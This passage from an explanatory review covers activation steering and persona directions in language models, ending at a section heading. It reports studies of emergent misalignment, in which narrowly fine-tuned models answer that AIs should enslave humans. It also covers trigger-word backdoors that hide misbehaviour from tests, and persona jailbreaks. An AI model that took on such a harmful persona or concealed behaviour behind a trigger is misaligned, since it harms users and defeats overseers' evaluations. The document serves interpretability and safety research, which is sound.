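# Do the perspectives inside a language model have separate activation directions, and can steering suppress a harmful one?

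## What does it mean for one model to contain several perspectives?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a large body of text by many authors, and afterwards it can continue a sermon, a physics lecture or an angry forum post in roughly the right voice. A perspective is a way of judging and speaking that a model can take on, such as one side of a debate. A persona is a perspective tied to a recognisable character, such as the default assistant or a reckless adviser. Some perspectives are harmful, and training can add unwanted ones. If each perspective had its own pattern in the numbers that the network computes, an engineer could perhaps find the harmful one and suppress it without changing the others.

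### Many authors in the training text

A language model is trained only on text, but Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that it can still come to represent something about the people who wrote that text. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces a sentence. The writer's beliefs and aims also constrain the next sentence, so a network that infers them well predicts better than one that doesn't. Suppose a text sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, and a plausible continuation requires some estimate of what else such a person believes. Such an estimate helps because people are fairly consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

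Andreas claims that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations causally affect the text the model produces. Andreas illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe another, and type-O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The articles aren't labeled with their author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token. The classifier identified the author's type correctly for 98% of new articles, which is probably about the highest accuracy possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap,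 one in sixteen type-O articles will start with five propositions from the same set, which lowers even a perfect classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for type-A articles, and it produced type-A propositions 89% of the time.

This network as a whole has no coherent view of its toy world, though it can write like someone who does. Andreas cautions that the experiments on real models surveyed in the paper show only limited aspects of belief or intention, useful for particular tasks, and not a general-purpose representation of an author's mind.

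### Base models and original models

A base model has had only this first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that it follows instructions and answers helpfully. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this second stage as refining one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in pretraining. They give the example of a base model writing a short story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job. To write it, the network has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues see the Assistant as the same general kind of character, although they are unsure how complete this account is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on stories about human characters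 carried arbitrary quirks over to the Assistant, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. This is one reason to doubt that the account is complete, because it's hard to see which ready-made character from pretraining would do that.

The original model is the instruction-tuned model before any harmful training. If a researcher compares a harmfully trained model with a base model instead, the differences will include the effects of instruction tuning as well as those of the harmful training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes pretrained models as mixtures of speakers, and argues that instruction tuning rewards one consistent voice and makes models less able to take on whichever personality fits the context. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can recognise when they are generating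 the text themselves, while base models cannot.

### Four ways a perspective gets there

The easiest way to bring out one perspective is with a prompt, which leaves the network's weights (its learned parameters) unchanged. Andreas discusses an experiment with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. Two other prompts changed this rate, though neither contained any information about the questions. One that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised it to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

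Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its outputs, can lead the model to write in several voices without being asked to. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, with that of DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base. Another language model labelled their reasoning on 8,262 problems. The share of reasoning traces with shifts of perspective was about 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace. In a smaller controlled experiment, the team rewarded a base model only for correct answers in the right format, and its self-questioning and changes of viewpoint still increased. Both results are counts of what appears in the text, so they don't show whether anything inside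 the network corresponds to each voice.

Developers can also train one model on the output of several debating ones. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), several copies of a model answer a question, read a summary of one another's answers, and answer again. A single model then trains on the responses that agree with the majority answer. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) keeps the consensus answer and a compressed rationale from the highest-scoring agent. Both procedures discard much of the disagreement before training, so the training data may not include the losing side. Kim and colleagues used data closer to a real transcript, fine-tuning small models on conversation-like reasoning before reinforcement learning. Accuracy then rose faster than it did after fine-tuning on monologue-like reasoning.

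A harmful perspective usually comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave harmful answers 0% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on narrow bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour.

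In one control, Betley and colleagues trained on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly request it, for example for teaching, and the broad misbehaviour did not follow. Only what the code implied about its writer had changed. Marks and colleagues read such results as evidence for their view that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably not a decent person in other respects. This explanation fits well, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason the misbehaviour spreads contested, since each rival account rests on different data, models and training set-ups. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Betley and colleagues also produced it in a base model, which shows that it can arise without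 instruction tuning, although they had to embed their questions in code to get answers they could score.

A harmful persona also differs from a weakened tendency to refuse. The insecure-code models still mostly refused openly harmful requests, and the models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

Researchers often train a fault into a model on purpose so that they can study it. The result is called a model organism. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, supplies 56 models with hidden behaviours such as geopolitical loyalties. Some model organisms contain a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Betley and colleagues made models that misbehave only if the user's message contains a particular word, so these models appear harmless in tests that leave the word out.

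### Activations and directions

To locate a perspective inside a model, we have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. For each token, this model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space along which some property of the text or speaker varies. Tam fed the model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found a direction with Republican tweets towards one end and Democratic tweets towards the other. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, just as combinations of two arrows on a tabletop can reach any point on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona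 Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated training domains share one small subspace, a "persona core". Such work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. Perspectives may be too complicated for this hypothesis to hold.

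### Four tests of separability

"Separable" can mean several things, and papers that use the word or something like it often establish only one of them. It is more useful to treat separability as four tests, each of which a perspective can pass or fail:

- Distinctness: its direction differs from the directions of other perspectives.
- Readability: the direction picks the perspective out in new text.
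- Control: editing activations along the direction changes the behaviour as expected.
- Selectivity: the same edit leaves other behaviour alone.

Tam's partisan direction does well on readability. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, the direction ranks them correctly about 94% of the time (0.935 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is chance). When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right for only 64.4% of tweets. The result on distinctness is less straightforward because the two parties are opposite ends of a single line. Their directions differ as much as two directions can, but subtracting the Republican direction is the same as adding the Democratic one. Steering along this line therefore can't push the model away from one party without pushing it towards the other.

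Tam pushed activations along the partisan direction on 150 political prompts and saw stances reverse. A sentence beginning "Medicare for All would" ended in praise after a push to the left and in "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Removing the partisan component worked less well, since the same sentence still came out against the policy. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, that later layers may rebuild it, or that some of it may be spread through the weights. A mild push left advice on cars and home energy unchanged but altered an answer about the American Dream. The edit also produced invented quotations from real politicians. Tam's evidence on these last points is mainly sample completions, which show that such effects occur but give little indication of how often.

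### Why one pass does not secure the next

Two directions in a high-dimensional space are easily distinct, even if they represent nothing. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, so they are almost perpendicular.

Two different directions may also have the same effect on a model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the output by roughly Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and the two edits can't be told apart from the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted directions for five traits, such as politeness,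 by two different methods in two small models. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions were about 123 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.54), but the resulting texts scored nearly alike. The similar scores could also mean that neither direction had much effect, so the algebra is the stronger evidence. Either way, finding two directions is weak evidence of two perspectives.

A direction can be readable in a model's activations even if steering along it does not control behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for a direction in the open model Gemma 3 4B that separates settled gains and losses from those that exist only on paper, a difference that affects how people gamble. They found one that worked on prompts it had not been fitted to, then steered the model along it while the model chose how much to bet. The median change was zero at every strength,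 and pushes in opposite directions both raised the average bet slightly, so the results do not look like control. The edits also garbled the format of many answers, which makes the null result slightly less reliable.

A signal can be readable to different degrees. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three things: reading a signal on familiar inputs, reading it after someone has changed the inputs it depends on, and using it to steer the model. Many reported successes are of the first kind, which a direction can achieve by merely tracking vocabulary or format.

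Even within a single direction, some features that help a classifier detect a property have less effect on the model's output than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that reads truthfulness from a model's activations. They broke it down using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that decomposes activations into features. Deleting features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. When they repeated the test over five seeds, the contrast was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applied the same idea by confining classifiers to directions with a large downstream effect, which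 made steering much better and reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a direction that reliably shifts behaviour a handle. Finding a handle doesn't establish that the model uses that direction to represent the concept when nobody is editing the model's activations. A handle might be enough for someone who only wants to suppress a harmful persona, provided that steering with it changes little else in the model's behaviour.

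Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours each and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so one can't predict the damage by checking that the directions are distinct. Part of the reason is that the similarity between two directions is a single value, but the side effect depends on which of the two is used for steering. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it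 less thorough. Ong and colleagues also tested the check practitioners use most, which is similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests. They found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusals, so a direction at right angles to refusal can still change what the model refuses.

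## How is a direction for a perspective found and edited?

Each of the four tests starts from a computed direction, and how it was computed affects what a pass means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) traces the basic idea to the word embeddings of 2013, which turn each word into a list of numbers and capture some analogies. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the early steering work on language models. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed a vector from a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used it to change the sentiment and topic of a model's text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues extended this to many pairs of prompts, and Arditi and colleagues changed how often models refuse by removing a single direction. Most of the methods below are variations on these.

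### The difference between two averages

The simplest method compares responses that show the perspective with responses that don't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to find directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). They asked a model the same questions under two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. One prompt encouraged the trait and the other asked only for helpful answers. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded incoherent answers, and kept an answer from the first prompt only if it scored at least 50 for the trait and one from the second only if it scored below 50. Without the trait cutoffs, the "sycophantic" average would include answers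 in which the model had ignored the instruction.

The next step is to average the activations in each set. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, who use the method to find backdoors, write the average at one layer as

μ = (1/N) Σᵣ (1/Tᵣ) Σₜ hᵣₜ

where hᵣₜ is the residual stream at token t of response r, Tᵣ is the number of tokens in that response and N is the number of responses. A long response therefore counts no more than a short one. If μ⁺ is the average with the perspective and μ⁻ the average without it, the direction is their difference divided by its length:

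b = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, averaging (3,1,0) for a harmful speaker and (1,1,0) for a careful one. The difference is (2,0,0), which we scale to length 1 to get the direction b = (1,0,0). To find how far a token's activations h lie along b, we multiply the matching entries of h and b and add the results. This number is the projection, b·h, which here is the first entry of h.

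Now suppose the harmful speaker also uses more slang, which raises the third number by 2. The harmful average becomes (3,1,2), the difference becomes (2,0,2), and the direction becomes about (0.71,0,0.71). This direction mixes harm and slang equally, because the subtraction doesn't separate them. A difference in topic can also affect the direction, for example if the harmful answers are mostly about weapons and the careful ones are mostly about gardening.

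The usual remedy is to match the two sets on everything else. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. The sentences in a pair show opposite ends of the trait but match in length, topic and syntax. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Nadaf, uses a stricter match called contrastive teacher forcing. The model processes the same response twice, once after a description of a reckless writer and once after a description of a cautious one, so the words of the response can't cause a difference in activations. But the descriptions differ in wording and sometimes in length, and this can still cause one.

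Nadaf therefore built subspaces for style and topic in the same way and measured how much of the persona subspace lies inside each. The overlap was 18% for style and 10% for topic, compared with about 0.16% expected by chance. So the persona subspace is partly stylistic, but most of it isn't style. An earlier version of the comparison used one formal-versus-casual contrast everywhere, which made style look more uniform across domains than it is. Nadaf replaced it with 12 contrasts of register, to match the 12 descriptions of reckless and cautious writers.

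*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering works most reliably for traits that affect the overall structure and style of a text. A "persona" direction could therefore pass a test of control mainly by changing style. In the same paper, when vectors from prompts designed to bring out a style were applied to summaries and emails, the traits appeared much less strongly. A direction that works on the kind of prompt that produced it may not work on other kinds.

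Averaging also hides disagreement between pairs. Two pairs with differences of (2,2,0) and (2,−2,0) have the same average, (2,0,0), as two pairs that both differ by (2,0,0), but neither of the first two pairs differs in that direction. Braun tested whether this affects steering in an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pair differences pointed the same way, and for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the direction. Researchers can check both properties with little extra work because they have already collected the activations they need.

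Braun also computed vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, which fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that different edits can have the same effect. It's therefore safer to say "a direction" for a perspective than "the direction".

### The main axes across many personas

To use a difference of averages, researchers must decide in advance which two things to compare. Lu and colleagues wanted to map many personas at once, so they had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. If a role had at least ten full responses, Lu and colleagues averaged their activations to get a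 vector, and they did the same separately for partial responses, so a role could have two vectors. This produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

Principal component analysis then looks for the directions along which these vectors vary most. If vᵢ is the vector for role i and v̄ is the average of all of them, the first component is the unit direction b that makes

Σᵢ (b·(vᵢ − v̄))²

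as large as possible. The second component does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on.

The components come without labels, so somebody has to interpret them by looking at the roles at each end. In all three models, the first seems to run from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. The second is less consistent across models. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B it appears to run from collective beings, such as hives and swarms, to individuals. In Gemma 2 27B it appears to run from informal to systematic, which may have more to do with style than with how a speaker judges things. The components also depend on the list of roles, so a list with many pirates would probably produce a pirate component, whether or not that distinction is important in the model.

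This is why Lu and colleagues recommend a difference of averages even here. Their "Assistant Axis" is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, but another model's first component might not match it.

Distance from the Assistant also doesn't measure harm. Prompting the model to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far from the Assistant, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. Suppressing the demon in particular therefore requires at least one other direction.

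Nadaf combines the two methods. Contrasting reckless and cautious writers gives 12 difference vectors at each of 24 layers, or 288 per domain. A calculation closely related to principal component analysis then finds the four main directions among them. These four directions define a subspace, which is useful if a perspective needs more than one direction.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without anyone telling it which personas exist. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes it as two steps:

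z = σ(xW₁ + c₁)
x̂ = zW₂ + c₂

The first step turns an activation x into a much longer list z, and the second computes an approximation x̂ of x from z. The function σ typically sets low values to zero, and training favors an x̂ that is close to x and uses few nonzero entries of z. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching row of W₂ is that feature's direction.

Researchers still have to find a particular persona among tens of thousands of features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched for such features using 42,500 samples from Gemma 3 4B, in which the model answered as the default Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) or wrote a story. They kept features that were active in a large share of the samples and that differed between the settings. Some of these might have responded only to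 the words "You are" at the start of a role prompt, so they changed the wording to "You're" or "Respond as" and dropped features that stopped responding. Finally, they checked that steering with each feature had a consistent effect. These filters reduced 31,357 active features at the middle layer to 225.

Another approach is to compare a model before and after harmful training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) introduced this for emergent misalignment. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025) later summarized the method, which first shortlists the features whose activations differ most between the two models and then samples completions.

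Harmful training also teaches a model about the subject of the training data, such as medicine, so features for that subject will shift too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up the comparison so that these shifts cancel out. It also leaves out the system prompt's tokens, which are the same whatever the model does. It then selects some features by hand from the 200 that rise most and the 200 that fall most in each domain, preferring those with descriptions such as deceptive language or a mocking tone. This is reasonable, but it could miss a harmful persona that works through features with unremarkable descriptions.

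The features also may not be real parts of the model's computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were partly random scored about as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing behaviour). So a readable description isn't much evidence that a feature is meaningful. The features may still be useful for steering, since *Steering LLMs?* reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at it.

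### Four edits

A researcher can use a direction to edit the model in several ways. The table shows what each edit does to two activations, using the direction b = (1,0,0) from the example. The first activation, h = (2.5,0.5,1), has a component of 2.5 along b. The second, (0.8,0.5,1), is milder, with a component of 0.8, which is already below the careful speaker's average of 1.

| Edit | Formula | (2.5,0.5,1) becomes | (0.8,0.5,1) becomes |
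|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4b | h ← h − 4b | (−1.5,0.5,1) | (−3.2,0.5,1) |
| Project out | h ← h − (b·h)b | (0,0.5,1) | (0,0.5,1) |
| Cap at 1 | h ← h − max(b·h − 1, 0)b | (1,0.5,1) | unchanged |
| Remove from the weights | W ← W − b(bᵀW) | depends on earlier layers | depends on earlier layers |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, and here that amount is too large. The careful speaker averages 1 along b, and the edited activation, at −1.5, is further from that average than the original was at 2.5. Later layers may never have received such an input during training. Subtracting only 1.5b would bring this activation to exactly 1, but it would push the milder one to −0.7. Adding a direction is the same edit with the opposite sign. With a sparse autoencoder, Danilov and colleagues add or subtract the feature's direction, scaled by twice the feature's peak activation.

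Projecting out removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains, so it can't overshoot past zero. But zero may not be neutral. The careful speaker's average is (1,1,0), and projecting out b turns it into (0,1,0), so the edit also changes harmless text. Kim, Lampos and Drayson avoid this by first subtracting from μ⁺ − μ⁻ the part that lies along the ordinary average, which in the example is the careful speaker's. This turns (2,0,0) into (1,−1,0), which is at right angles to (1,1,0). Projecting out this new direction leaves the careful average unchanged and turns the harmful average, (3,1,0), into (2,2,0), which points the same way as the careful one.

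Projecting out a confounded direction can also leave some of the harm in place and change other features. For example, if we project out the mixture of harm and slang, (0.71,0,0.71), the activation (2.5,0.5,1) becomes (0.75,0.5,−0.75). Harm falls from 2.5 to 0.75, and slang falls from 1 to −0.75.

The formula for projecting out a whole subspace is h ← h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. When Q has only one column, this is the formula in the table.

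Capping changes an activation only when its projection passes a threshold, so it leaves the milder activation alone. Lu and colleagues use the mirror image of the version in the table. Their direction points towards the Assistant, so they set a minimum, τ:

h ← h − min(b·h − τ, 0)b

The cap raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To choose τ, the researchers tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections from 912,000 responses, given by the default Assistant and by other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving the model's abilities. It was also close to the Assistant's average projection, so the cap holds the model near its normal value. The method assumes that the data used to set τ resembles what users will send.

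The edit to the weights is permanent. Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, once through a part called attention and once through a part called the MLP. Each part ends by multiplying its internal activations z by an output matrix W. After the edit, b·(Wz) = 0 for every z, so that part can no longer add anything along b. Suppose that a layer receives (0.5,0.3,1) and adds (2,0.2,0) to reach our activation of (2.5,0.5,1). The edited layer adds only (0,0.2,0), so the result is (0.5,0.5,1). The first 0.5 remains because it came from earlier layers, and editing this layer changes only what this layer adds.

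Kim, Lampos and Drayson edit layers 12 to 34 in order and recompute the activations after each one, since every edit changes what the next layer receives. They also adjust the edit so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. An edited model needs no extra computation when it runs, and nobody has to switch the steering on. But the change applies to every input, with no equivalent of a threshold to limit it.

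Deleting a sparse autoencoder feature usually has little effect, because one concept may be spread over several features and the model may hold the same information at several tokens. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was connected to. They therefore steer strongly in both directions. This shows what a feature can do, but activations this large may never occur without steering, so the size of the effect doesn't measure how much the feature normally contributes.

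### Layers, tokens and doses

Researchers find the best layer for an edit partly by trial and error. An edit at a late layer has little computation left to influence. Danilov and colleagues skipped layer 29 of a 34-layer model because steering there had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues found that capping was useful only when it covered several layers at once, possibly because later layers can add the missing component back. Their best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate direction for each layer. They seem to have chosen these settings using the same test prompts that they report results on, which could make the results look slightly too good. But they also replayed several longer conversations with the edit in place.

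Researchers have to choose which tokens to read a direction from and which tokens to edit with it. *Persona Non Grata* reads the activation at the last token of each sentence, which is simple but relies on a single position. Lu and colleagues average over the whole response. Danilov and colleagues read the tokens "you" and "I", as well as those between the user's message and the reply, where the model may be preparing how to answer. Researchers usually edit every token, including those in the user's message, so the edit can change how the model reads a request as well as how it replies. Steering with one group of features that Danilov and colleagues studied made the Assistant interrupt a role to comment on it, but in longer conversations this happened only if the steering covered at least part of a user's message.

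Doses are hard to compare between papers. Angell and colleagues add a multiple of a difference of averages, so their unit depends on how far apart the two averages were. In the worked example, one unit of that kind would be 2b. Nadaf instead uses

h ← h + αsb

where s is the median length of an activation at that layer. A dose of α = 0.3 then moves the activation by 30% of its typical length, whichever layer it is applied to.

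### Checking the result

Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original Qwen2.5 14B Instruct model, then repeated the experiment with a random direction at the same doses. The model gave 700 responses at each dose. A judge counted a response as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| Dose α | Misaligned (persona) | Coherent (persona) | Misaligned (random) | Coherent (random) |
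|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The misalignment rates average over groups of questions and leave out some answers, which is probably why 5.4% can exceed 4.7%.)

The measured rate of misalignment fell sharply between doses of 0.3 and 0.5 because most of the answers became incoherent. Of the few that were still coherent at 0.5, 87% were misaligned. An edit meant to suppress a harmful persona can also bring the measured rate of harm to zero by making the model incoherent, so a low rate means little unless most of the answers are still coherent.

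Checking coherence isn't enough either, because the judge prompt that Angell and colleagues use allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A model could lose much of its knowledge and still pass. Lu and colleagues also tested their capped models on following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. They included emotional intelligence because they suspected that keeping a model close to the Assistant might weaken its softer skills.

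A matched random control tests whether an effect depends on the chosen direction or would follow from any edit of that size. For addition, the random direction should have the same length as the chosen one. In Nadaf's experiment, the random direction produced no misaligned answers at doses up to 0.3, so the size of the edit can't explain the 45.4%.

Random directions sometimes have more effect than this, however. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 of them at each of three layers, using the same scaling and steering test as for real features. Between 40% and 72% had a consistent effect on the text, with the highest share at the earliest layer. Most of these effects were hard to classify, and no random direction brought out the Assistant's identity or habits, though some real features did. Showing that an edit changes the text is therefore not enough, so the random control has to be scored on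 the specific behaviour that the direction is supposed to govern.

When researchers project out a subspace, they usually compare the result with removing a random subspace of the same number of dimensions. This control is weaker than it sounds. In a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average 4/5,120, or about 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Nadaf points out that the persona subspace contains a much larger share. If removing the random subspace does no harm, that therefore doesn't show whether the persona subspace matters because of its content or because the model uses it heavily. A better control would be a subspace with the same share of the activations but no known connection to the persona. Nadaf didn't run this control and tested only one random subspace, so there is no estimate of how much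 the result would vary with another.

Danilov and colleagues come closer to such a control in a separate experiment, which measured how far steering moves the model along the axis between the Assistant and the model's other characters. They compared each chosen feature with 40 random features from the same autoencoder, and subtracted the movement they would expect from the feature's angle to that axis alone.

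## Are prompted personas separate directions or mixtures of shared ones?

Prompts are the cleanest way to compare personas inside a model, because they change its activations but not its weights. A model can play hundreds of characters, but Lu and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the differences between roles. If each character had its own direction, we would expect hundreds of directions.

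### A map of 275 roles

Explaining 70% of the variance between role vectors took 4 principal components for Gemma 2 27B, 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report these figures in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds.

With so few dimensions, most roles have to overlap. A four-dimensional space has room for only four directions at right angles to one another, and two random directions in it typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.5, compared with less than 0.02 in the full residual stream. So if the pirate and prophet roles differ mostly in those four dimensions, steering the model away from the pirate will usually also move it towards or away from the prophet.

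Each role could still have a small direction of its own in the remaining 30% of the variance. The map also leaves out variation within a role, which averaging removes. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response.

Among the first ten components, the default Assistant is extreme only on the first. If the lowest and highest roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the Assistant is 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. The roles' positions on the first component also agree closely between models, with correlations above 0.92. Qwen and Llama still agree on the second component (0.89), but Gemma's correlation with each is below 0.61, and its third component is nearly unrelated to theirs.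 The first component, which measures likeness to the Assistant, is therefore the only one we can expect to find in another model. Likeness to the Assistant was also the first component when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, with flippant and bitter at one end and calm and methodical at the other.

Other lists of personas produce other axes. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) found a first component running from a refusing persona to a frustrated one. The personas kept a similar order along it from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. The number of dimensions also varies. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports that eight vectors for reasoning personas span the equivalent of only 1.85 to 3.74 directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*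 (2026) found that a measure of the same kind fell for 1,000 prompted personas after fine-tuning on insecure code.

Much of this structure may date from pretraining. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that the instruction-tuned version had written, repeated the analysis and found nearly identical components. This is weak evidence because both versions read the same text, so the match could partly reflect differences in the text itself, such as those between a pirate's words and a consultant's. A steering experiment gives better evidence. The team took the Assistant Axis from instruction-tuned models and added it to the activations of two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose, so the direction had a related effect even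 in models that hadn't been trained to be assistants.

In instruction-tuned models, the axis controls whether the model leaves the Assistant persona, but not which persona replaces it. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that models usually adopt while still calling themselves an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on these roles fully. As an economist, Qwen normally said that a lab in China had developed it, but after steering it claimed to come from São Paulo. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma mostly invented nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical voice that was in none of the prompts.

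Steering towards the Assistant instead reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a model a persona to get around its safety training. But a model's position on the axis is only a moderate guide to harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and then asked them a harmful question in the next. Distance from the Assistant in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The Assistant Axis therefore does fairly well on readability and control when the aim is to tell whether the model is speaking as the Assistant and to steer it towards or away from that role. It does badly on distinctness for a particular harmful role, such as the demon, because the angel is about as far from the Assistant.

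### What roleplay characters share with the Assistant

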